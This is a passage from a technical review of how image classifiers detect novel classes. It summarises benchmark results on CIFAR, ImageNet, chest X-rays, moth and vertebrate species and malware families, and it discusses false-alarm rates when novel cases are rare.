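| CIFAR-100, 10 and 10 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), 6 and 4 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 dissimilar | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 similar | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The prediction held on all five tests, but the results also fit Li and colleagues' explanation that irrelevant feature directions weaken the Mahalanobis score. Other researchers have obtained better results with this score. Țifrea and colleagues measured 0.79 on their CIFAR-10 split, though they tuned the score on novel examples.

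The largest class score's small advantage over the softmax score does fit the hypothesis. If two classes have scores of 10 and 2, the softmax function gives the first a probability of 0.9997. Halving every feature activation halves both scores but lowers the probability only to 0.98. The largest class score therefore reflects a general loss of familiar features more directly than the softmax probability does.

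Another prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects in the test with marked objects, the AUROC for distinguishing known from novel images fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. In the hospital, a pacemaker that covers part of a familiar pneumonia might similarly cause a false alarm.

The third prediction was that training on additional labelled classes would improve detection by producing more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer treated ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. When testing for novelty, they ignored the second network's scores for the 80 extra classes. Its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.76 for the first network. Many of its features were also more specialised. A few were active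 on 2% or fewer of the known test images, whereas every feature in the first network was active on at least a fifth of them.

The second network was trained on nine times as many images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more classes. Some of the extra classes may also have resembled the novel ones. Still, the result suggests that the hospital could improve detection by training its network on more lung conditions, even ones it doesn't need to diagnose.

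According to the hypothesis, detectors will miss images that contain a novel object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the expected features. A patient who has both influenza and the new disease would be such a case. The experiment with marked objects could not test this, because Dietterich and Guyer removed all photographs with more than one object. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, but that would not help when two diseases affect the same part of the lung.

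Images of single objects can also look too familiar to a network to be detected as unseen. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. They also found that several detectors based on class scores performed near chance on the "striped" category of a collection of texture photographs. ImageNet's known classes include zebras and tigers, so stripes may be familiar to these networks even without an animal.

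Dietterich and Guyer suspect this limitation comes from learning features without examples of the novel classes. They compare it to an experiment from 1970 in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines became almost blind to lines in the other direction. As a possible remedy, they propose training a general detector of interesting image content. If the detector picks out a region that activates few known features, that region could contain a novel object. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) also builds on the hypothesis and adds a score for novelty in the input to the usual score for familiar features.

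### Accuracy on known classes and similarity to novel ones

If better features make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, more accurate classifiers should also be better detectors. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and the AUROC for detecting novel ones. They used three training methods on standard datasets ranging from handwritten digits to a small version of ImageNet. Part of this correlation must come from differences between the datasets, since known digits are easier to classify than photographs, and unseen digits are easier to detect.

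Their larger experiment used networks that were all trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They tested these networks on two sets of 1,000 other categories from the full ImageNet collection, one similar in meaning to the known classes and one dissimilar. Across network designs, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for similar classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, both correlations were at least 0.99.

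Vaze and colleagues then improved a simple classifier with longer training, more varied image alterations and other standard techniques. They used its largest class score to detect unseen classes. This approach set new records on four of six benchmarks. A specialised method given the same training improvements did hardly any better. Comparing detectors can therefore be misleading if one of the underlying classifiers was trained better.

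Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the link. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the known-class inputs to which it assigns a probability of 80%. They argue that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of a new class. But calibration concerns only inputs from known classes. In the example with two known clusters in a plane, the class probabilities were exact, so the classifier was perfectly calibrated, yet using them to detect a new class at (6, 0) gave an AUROC of only 0.02. A more plausible explanation is that more accurate networks learn features more specific to the known classes, though the correlation alone cannot establish this.

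The link also weakens among the most accurate networks. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks using the softmax score. AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, networks with similar accuracy differed more in how well they detected unseen ImageNet categories, partly because of their pretraining data.

The same network has more trouble detecting unseen classes when they resemble known ones. Dietterich and Guyer used two sets of novel ImageNet categories compiled by Vaze and colleagues, one similar to the known classes and one dissimilar. With one 34-layer network, the AUROC of the largest class score was 0.82 on the dissimilar categories and 0.73 on the similar ones. If the scores followed the normal model from earlier, detecting 95% of novel images would require flagging 64% of known images for the dissimilar categories and 78% for the similar ones.

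*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) measures similarity by the number of steps between categories in a hierarchy of labels. It uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a model confidently mistakes a very similar novel class for a known one. Vaze and colleagues found that performance depended far more on which classes were novel than on the usual measure of difficulty, which is based on the number of novel classes.

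### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. A classifier is trained to choose among known labels. A boundary score measures whether that choice is uncertain, and a cluster score measures whether the features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, so better formulas for either kind of score don't solve the basic problem.

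Li and colleagues estimated how much the features themselves limit detection by training a linear classifier to separate known from novel images, using labelled features of both. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no such labels. They applied it to four networks trained on ImageNet, with three collections of novel images. On ImageNet-OOD, the hardest collection, even the oracle could not separate the two groups clearly. It still did better than every standard detector they tried, so the features contained signs of novelty that those detectors did not use.

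Li and colleagues describe the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any method based on these features, but their experiment shows this only for linear classifiers of the last-layer features. A curved boundary might separate more images, as it does with the four corners of a square, and earlier layers might keep differences that the last layer has lost.

The directions that reveal novelty also depend on the novel class. In one network, Li and colleagues kept only the 32 directions with the most variation in a mixture of known images and images from ImageNet-OOD. This made the Mahalanobis score better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images but much worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. Tuning a detector to one kind of novelty can therefore reduce its ability to find another.

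Describing the known clusters more accurately does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the Mahalanobis score's fitted ellipsoid with a sphere. The fit to the known data got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. The fitted ellipsoid gives little weight to directions in which known images vary a lot, and some of these directions apparently separated the novel classes from the known ones.

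These experiments support the claim that no score computed from fixed features is reliable for every new class. Such scores may still be useful. The correlations found by Vaze and colleagues are evidence that an uncertain classifier or a lack of familiar features is often a sign of a new class, though neither defines one.

Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution. This can be done with an unlabelled batch if the batch already contains the new class. Methods that fine-tune the network on the batch, such as ERD, have a further advantage over the oracle because they can change the features.

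### Large pretrained networks

Pretraining on a broader collection can also give a network features that the known classes alone would not require. Li and colleagues measured how many novel images various networks accepted at a threshold that let 95% of known ImageNet images pass. The table compares a network trained only on ImageNet with CLIP, which learns from images and text, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far larger collections. ImageNet-OOD contains unseen object categories, while the texture collection is less like ImageNet.

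| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax score | ImageNet-OOD, largest class score | Textures, softmax score | Textures, largest class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The larger networks did better on both collections, but even the best result left more than a third of the textures and almost half of the unseen objects undetected. The networks in the table differ in size, design and pretraining, so we can't attribute the gains to the data alone. For the ResNet-50, the largest class score was much better than the softmax score on textures but slightly worse on unseen objects. Textures may lack many of the features that objects share, which would explain this difference.

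The DINOv2 network still had the problems that Li and colleagues had found in smaller networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95. The best standard detector scored well below the oracle, and using novel images to choose the right feature directions closed much of that gap. The oracle's error on these images shrank very slowly as networks grew.

A class can be missing from the classifier's labels and still have appeared in pretraining. Some of the best of the 54 networks compared were pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K, which has many thousands of categories, and then trained further on the 1,000 known classes. ImageNet-OOD draws its images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already seen the supposedly novel classes with their labels. Their AUROC was markedly higher than that of networks with about the same accuracy on known classes. Vaze and colleagues had noticed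 the same advantage in a pretrained transformer, whose pretraining data included categories from both of their sets of novel classes.

The overlap is harder to check for image-text models because their training images have free-form captions instead of labels from a fixed list. The CLIP networks in the comparison of 54 were trained on LAION, a vast collection of captioned images from the web that almost certainly includes many of the objects in ImageNet-OOD. The table's results for CLIP are therefore better evidence about categories missing from a classifier's label list than about objects absent from the network's training data.

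Whether exposure to the held-out classes during pretraining makes a test unfair depends on the application. A company that sorts photographs of household goods may only want to know when a product is missing from its list, so a pretrained network that has seen similar products is a sensible choice. A hospital that needs to detect a new disease can't rely on such exposure, because the disease did not exist when the pretraining data was collected. Broad pretraining can still help if its features happen to distinguish the new disease, but a good result on familiar objects is little evidence that they will.

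Țifrea and colleagues found this limit even on simple images. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K did poorly at detecting X-rays of unknown diseases. It also did poorly on unseen classes of clothing and house numbers, which ERD detected well.

### What the test images really contain

A test of novel-class detection is reliable only if its labels are correct. A detector that accepts a "novel" image showing a known object is penalised for a correct decision. A detector can also score well without recognising any new class if all the novel images differ from the known ones in style.

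Researchers have built collections to avoid these problems. ImageNet-OOD excludes categories that overlap in meaning with the 1,000 known ones. Its images also come from the ImageNet family, so researchers can more cleanly separate the effect of new classes from that of changes in style. NINCO was also built to correct how researchers test detectors for ImageNet. Harun and colleagues used it, but their headline figures are averages over NINCO and seven other collections. Some of those seven show pets and common objects, so known classes may appear among the OOD images. If so, some of the 65% of OOD images that their best network accepted were not errors.

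Even careful filtering requires deciding what counts as a class. Vaze and colleagues criticised existing benchmarks for leaving this undefined, and proposed tests on bird species, car models and aircraft variants, which experts have already defined. Novel classes in these tests can differ from known ones only in small details, as the new pneumonia does.

The right level of detail depends on what the detector is for. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detector that models how common each breed is would rate a typical dog as far more anomalous than a typical cat. That doesn't help someone looking for other kinds of animal, but someone looking for a new breed of dog would need a detector that preserves those differences.

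## Evidence from medicine, biology and malware

New diseases, species and malware families reach classifiers that have no label for them. Researchers usually simulate this by leaving known classes out of training, though biologists have also tested detectors on species that nobody has yet described. In this section, an input is OOD if its disease, species or malware family is missing from the training labels, except in the medical tests that use unrelated or badly prepared images as OOD inputs.

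### Three kinds of unfamiliar medical image

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three reasons for a diagnostic system to reject an image. The image may be unrelated to the task, like a wrist X-ray sent to a system for chest X-rays. It may show the right part of the body but be blurred or taken from the wrong angle. Or it may be a good image of a disease missing from the training data.

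The benchmark covers frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), side-view chest X-rays from the PadChest collection, retinal photographs and slides of lymph-node tissue. For both chest collections, Cao and colleagues trained classifiers on ten findings and held out four: enlarged hearts, nodules, masses and air around the lung. They let each detector use one held-out condition for tuning and tested it on the other three. Half of the test images were novel, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

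Many detectors did well on unrelated and badly prepared images, but none did significantly better than guessing on unseen chest diseases. Cao and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Unrelated and badly prepared images lay apart from the known X-rays, but unseen diseases were mixed in with them and did not form the separate clusters that many detectors rely on. A two-dimensional map can hide differences in higher dimensions, but this one is consistent with the detectors' results.

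ERD, which fine-tunes networks on differently labelled copies of the unlabelled batch, raised the benchmark's average AUROC to 0.91, from 0.85 for the best earlier method. This average covers all three kinds of novelty, and a detector that was perfect on two kinds and no better than chance on the third would still average 0.83 if each counted equally. The table therefore gives the separate results that Țifrea and colleagues report, with AUROC first and TNR@95 second.

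| Known images | Novel images | ERD | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | Chest X-rays from PadChest | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.38 |
| NIH chest X-rays | Unseen diseases from NIH | 0.46 / 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.04 |
| PadChest X-rays | Other views, and X-rays of children | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.61 |
| PadChest X-rays | Unseen diseases from PadChest | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.54 / 0.07 |
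| Retinal photographs from a diabetes collection | Retinal photographs from a glaucoma collection | 0.91 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.20 |

On the NIH images, ERD distinguished unseen diseases from known classes slightly worse than chance. It did better on PadChest, but detecting 95% of the images with unseen diseases also meant flagging 83% of the images from known classes. The good result on retinal photographs is hard to interpret because the known and unseen classes come from different collections. ERD can separate collections even when their classes are the same, as it did with the two versions of CIFAR-10.

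These tests favoured ERD because Țifrea and colleagues scored the networks on the same batch they had used for fine-tuning, and because half the cases in each batch were novel. A shortage of novel cases therefore cannot explain the failure on NIH.

### Why unseen chest diseases are hard to find

ERD normally starts from a network that already diagnoses the known diseases, which might lead it to associate new diseases with known diagnoses from the start. When Țifrea and colleagues instead started from weights trained on general photographs, the AUROC was 0.50 on NIH and 0.72 on PadChest, so the starting weights are probably not the main problem.

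They also tried a larger transformer, four times as many fine-tuning steps and different learning rates. The transformer still did poorly, even though they used their knowledge of the novel images to pick the best of three detection scores. They suspect that X-rays look so unlike the photographs used in pretraining that the transformer maps known and novel X-rays to the same small region of feature space. This explanation applies less obviously to ERD, which changes the features during fine-tuning.

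Detection may also fail because some signs of disease are small and local. If the system shrinks an X-ray 35 centimetres wide to 224 pixels across, a nodule one centimetre wide spans about six pixels and fills less than 0.1% of the image. Differences in posture or body size could easily outweigh the nodule's effect. But an enlarged heart is not a small sign, so size alone would not explain a failure on all four conditions. Results pooled over several diseases cannot show which ones a detector missed.

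Patients may also have several conditions at once. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis predicts that detectors will miss a new disease in an X-ray that also shows a known one. ERD could miss it too, because all its copies learn the known diagnosis from the training images.

Noisy labels could lower the measured performance even of a good detector. Suppose a share a of the supposedly novel test images contains no novel disease, and a share b of the supposedly known ones does contain one. If these errors are unrelated to the detection score, then

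measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − ½).

If 10% of the test labels in each group were wrong, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.82. For it to appear as 0.54, the two error rates would have to add up to 90%, so mistakes in the test labels alone are unlikely to explain results this close to chance. Errors in the training labels could do more harm, because if images labelled as known classes show the held-out disease, the network learns to give that disease a known label.

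Cao and colleagues test none of these causes in their main text. A useful control would be to train an ordinary classifier on labelled examples of the held-out disease and test it on new images. If it reached an AUROC of 0.90, the total variation distance between known and novel images would have to be at least 0.55, apart from sampling error. The images would then contain enough information for detection, and the failure would be due to the detector. If the classifier also failed, the disease might not be visible at that resolution, or the labels might be too poor to learn from.

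### New species among many similar ones

Species recognition requires fine distinctions, and its classes vary greatly in size because people photograph some species far more often than others. This imbalance violates the balanced-cluster assumption in ERD's theorem. It also makes false alarms harder to control. If a tenth of all known images belong to rare species, a detector that flags 10% of those images and none of the others has an overall false-alarm rate of only 1%.

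Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues (2024), in *COOD*, studied a classifier that correctly identified 86.3% of images across 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates. COOD uses a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to combine 19 detection scores. The scores include the highest class probability and distances to the nearest training images. Another score counts the steps in the biological family tree between the classifier's prediction and the species of the nearest training images. Hogeweg and colleagues suggest that these two differ more often for new species because no training data fix the decision boundaries where those species fall.

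The next table shows the share of novel images each method detected when it flagged 1% of the correctly classified known images.

| Novel images | Number tested | COOD | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates from outside Norway | 230 | 65.7% | 28.7% |
| Norwegian species other than vertebrates | 5,617 | 91.3% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet photographs without organisms | 5,706 | 94.6% | 55.3% |

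COOD missed about a third of the animals closely related to the known species but less than a tenth of the more distant ones. The figure for close relatives is uncertain by about six percentage points either way because it comes from only 230 images. COOD had an advantage over the class probability because Hogeweg and colleagues trained the random forest on other images from the same novel groups. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that it would detect a group missing from that training.

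The false-alarm rate of 1% leaves out known animals that the classifier misidentified. COOD flagged between 15% and 36% of these, depending on the type of mistake. Including those flags raises its false-alarm rate to about 4.3% of all known images. Many of these alarms would still help a user, since the classifier's answer was wrong.

### Moths from near and far

A larger test uses moths, many of which experts can identify from photographs. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 detection methods in three regions. Each region's test images showed unseen moths from the surrounding area, unseen moths from Australia, and other insects and spiders. The moth photographs came from the same public database as the training images, which reduces differences in source and style. The table shows AUROCs for three methods.

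| Known moths | Method | Local moths | Australian moths | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | Softmax score | 0.867 | 0.936 | 0.943 |
| Northeastern North America | Mahalanobis score | 0.736 | 0.792 | 0.944 |
| Northeastern North America | Training with other moth species | 0.874 | 0.951 | 0.925 |
| Central America | Softmax score | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Central America | Mahalanobis score | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.921 |
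| Central America | Training with other moth species | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.912 |

Local moths were the hardest to detect, probably because more of them belong to the same genus as a known species. Distance from the known clusters worked well for non-moth animals but much less well for local moths. This fits the earlier evidence that fine differences between related classes can disappear among irrelevant variation in feature space. Performance could also vary widely between training runs. In northeastern North America, the nearest-neighbour score averaged an AUROC of 0.643 on local moths, with a standard deviation of 0.176 over three runs.

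Training with extra moth species, which belonged to neither the known nor the test classes, helped most in Central America, where there were far fewer labelled images. Chen and colleagues also left out genera that occurred only among the novel species, so a network could not succeed by learning to reject a whole genus. When they replaced the extra moths with general photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.853 on local moths but rose slightly on other animals, from 0.913 to 0.939.

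Chen and colleagues used a subset of images to check whether a detector might have relied on the background instead of the insect. Hiding the background lowered the AUROC of the softmax score only from 0.80 to 0.76, but hiding the moth lowered it to 0.47, so the backgrounds alone were not enough to distinguish new species from known ones.

Pretraining on related animals also helped. With weights from BioCLIP, a network pretrained on images of many species, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 0.902 on local moths, compared with 0.850 for a similar network pretrained on ImageNet. To keep the test fair, Chen and colleagues excluded novel species that had appeared in BioCLIP's training data. Moths share wing shapes and patterns with their relatives, so pretraining on those relatives provides more relevant features than general photographs provide for X-rays.

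*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links each extra species to the known species it most resembles, then learns a separate rejection boundary for each known species. On local Central American moths, the same network reached an AUROC of 0.929 without the extra species, 0.949 with a simpler use of them, and 0.958 with the full method. The separate boundaries and other refinements therefore added only about 0.01.

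A second version of the method uses each photograph's location. It raised the AUROC on Australian moths from 0.987 to 0.997, but the known moths are Central American, so location alone is almost enough to distinguish the two groups. Location helps less with a new species that lives beside its known relatives.

General image-and-language models can also decline to name a species, but a high refusal rate does not by itself show that they can detect novel ones. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such models. They scored between 55% and 88% on rare and possibly undescribed insects, with credit for answering "Unknown". Claude 3 Opus had one of the highest scores, but it did not name a species for any known insect. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the known images and wrongly did so for about 45% of the novel ones. Newer models may do better, but any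 test needs to report how often a model names a species for both known and novel insects.

### Unseen malware families

Malware analysts group malicious programs into families that share code or behaviour. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) treats unseen families as a form of concept drift, a change over time in the data a classifier receives. It uses an autoencoder to learn a distance measure and flags programs far from the known classes.

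Yang, Guo and colleagues tested CADE on Android malware, leaving out one family at a time, and on network attacks. They report that it detected the unseen families effectively. This supports the assumption that new families often differ from all known ones. But analysts had already identified the families that were left out, so the result cannot show whether the next new family will differ as much.

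The choice of features limits which differences a detector can use. Supplementary material for *CADE* describes inputs that record whether a program contains certain strings, requests certain permissions or calls certain operating system functions. The inputs covered only features found in the training data, between 5,055 and 7,296 of them depending on which family was left out. This is realistic, since nobody can list the features of future malware, but a new family's most distinctive feature may be missing from the input. Yang, Guo and colleagues then removed the features that varied least, keeping about 1,000. This could remove a feature that is rare today but common in the next family.

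CADE learns its distances separately from the malware classifier, so it can detect differences that the classifier does not use. This helps when the classifier is confidently wrong, but CADE can also raise unnecessary alarms when a change has no effect on the classifier's decisions. A detector that monitors only the classifier's outputs avoids some of these alarms, but it may miss a new family that the classifier confidently assigns to an old one.

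### Drift within known families

A known malware family can also change as its developers add functions, rewrite code to evade detection or use a new version of the operating system. The label stays the same, but the new samples lie farther from the training data, as samples from a new family would.

Suppose that a known family's scores follow a normal distribution and that the threshold falsely flags 5% of its programs. If an update raises the average score by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 26%, and if it raises the average by two, the rate rises to 64%. A new family with the same distribution of scores as the updated one would be flagged at the same rate, so no threshold on this score could tell it from the updated known family.

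Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on its purpose. If the classifier no longer recognises the updated family, an analyst may want to retrain it, even though the family isn't new. If the analyst is looking for new families, the same alarm wastes time. A developer can estimate how often these alarms occur by training on old samples and scoring newer ones from the same families. A random split would hide the problem, because the training set would contain the later versions.

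Comparing an unlabelled batch with the training set flags known malware families that have drifted as well as new ones. To tell them apart, an analyst needs labels for some of the flagged programs or evidence that stays the same across updates, such as shared code.

### When an adversary chooses the new samples

Malware authors can change their programs to deceive a particular detector, which diseases and moths do not do. The worst-case theorems are therefore more relevant to malware, because an attacker who can test programs against the detector may be able to find a novel distribution that escapes it.

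Suppose a typical program in family A has 20 features, and a detector counts the differences between a new program's features and this list, accepting the program if there are at most ten. A program from a new family shares eight features with family A, lacks the other 12 and has ten of its own. It has 22 differences, so the detector flags it. The attacker then adds the 12 missing features as unused strings and permissions. The program still does everything it did before, but it now has only ten differences, so the detector accepts it. If six of its own features never appeared in the training data, the detector would not count them, leaving only four differences.

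An attacker who perfectly copied the feature distribution of a known family would reduce the total variation distance to zero, and no score based on those features could do better than chance. Other evidence, such as what the program does when it runs, may still reveal the difference. The need to preserve the program's harmful function also limits what the attacker can change.

The damage from new malware depends on which cluster it imitates. If the classifier assigns it to a known malware family, a security system may still block it, although analysts get the wrong name and may miss the new threat. Malware that passes for harmless software is more dangerous. An attacker could also release only a few samples at a time, so that no batch contains enough to form a cluster, or send many strange but harmless programs so that analysts overlook the important alarms.

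### False alarms when novel cases are rare

When novel cases are rare, most alarms can be false, even without an adversary. ERD's TNR@95 on the CIFAR-10 split is 0.57, which means that it flags 43% of known cases when it detects 95% of novel ones. If 1% of 10,000 cases were novel, a detector with these rates would flag 95 of the 100 novel cases and about 4,257 of the 9,900 known ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be about 2.2%.

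The next table applies the same arithmetic to other results, again with 10,000 cases, 1% of them novel. The calculation assumes that the error rates from each test still apply.

| Source of the error rates | Novel cases caught | Known cases flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERD, CIFAR-10 split | 95% | 43% | 95 | 4,257 | 2.2% |
| ERD, unseen diseases in PadChest | 95% | 83% | 95 | 8,217 | 1.1% |
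| CUBE, new moths from Panama | 95% | 16.1% | 95 | 1,594 | 5.6% |
| COOD, vertebrates from outside Norway | 65.7% | 4.3% | 66 | 426 | 13% |

For half of all alarms to be correct at 95% detection, a detector could flag at most 95 of the 9,900 known cases, which requires a TNR@95 of 0.99. Accepting a lower detection rate can make the workload manageable, as with COOD, but COOD then misses a third of the novel cases. ERD's precision could also be lower than the table suggests, because ERD did worse when Choi and colleagues reduced the share of novel images in the batch.

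The moth images from Panama show the effect in real data. Chen and colleagues photographed 133 species there that were missing from the training labels. Nearly 60 of these are probably unknown to science, because their DNA differed by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database, a common threshold for separating similar species. On these images, Tan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.961 but an AUPR of only 0.388. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the precision averaged over all detection rates.

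There were 197 novel images from Panama and 18,163 known images in the main test set. If the calculation used all of them, about 1.1% were novel, close to the share in the illustration. The AUROC could then be high while the AUPR was modest, because even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms among so many known images. The novel images also came from a different source than the known ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

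### Replayed data and deployed systems

All these novelty tests, including the one with new species from Panama, use previously collected data. Researchers can run many detectors on the same inputs with known labels, so the tests are well suited to comparing methods and finding classes they miss. They cannot show how often new classes arrive, whether experts have time to check the alarms or how attackers respond to a detector.

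A replay is more realistic with images from the field. Open-Insect contains high-resolution photographs but no images from camera traps. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024), which describes the dataset behind Open-Insect, lists shifts between data sources among the main difficulties of insect monitoring. *A machine learning pipeline for automated insect monitoring* (2024) measured one such shift. Its moth classifier correctly identified 86% of held-out images from a public database but only 78% of those in a small set from moth traps. The test covers known species, so it doesn't measure novelty detection, but errors on known species can also cause false alarms.

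A study of a deployed detector could measure precision directly by having experts check every alarm. Measuring how many novel cases it missed would be harder. In the illustration with 10,000 cases, the detector leaves 5,648 unflagged, and five of these are novel. If experts checked a random 500 of the unflagged cases, they would have a 63% chance of finding none of the five.
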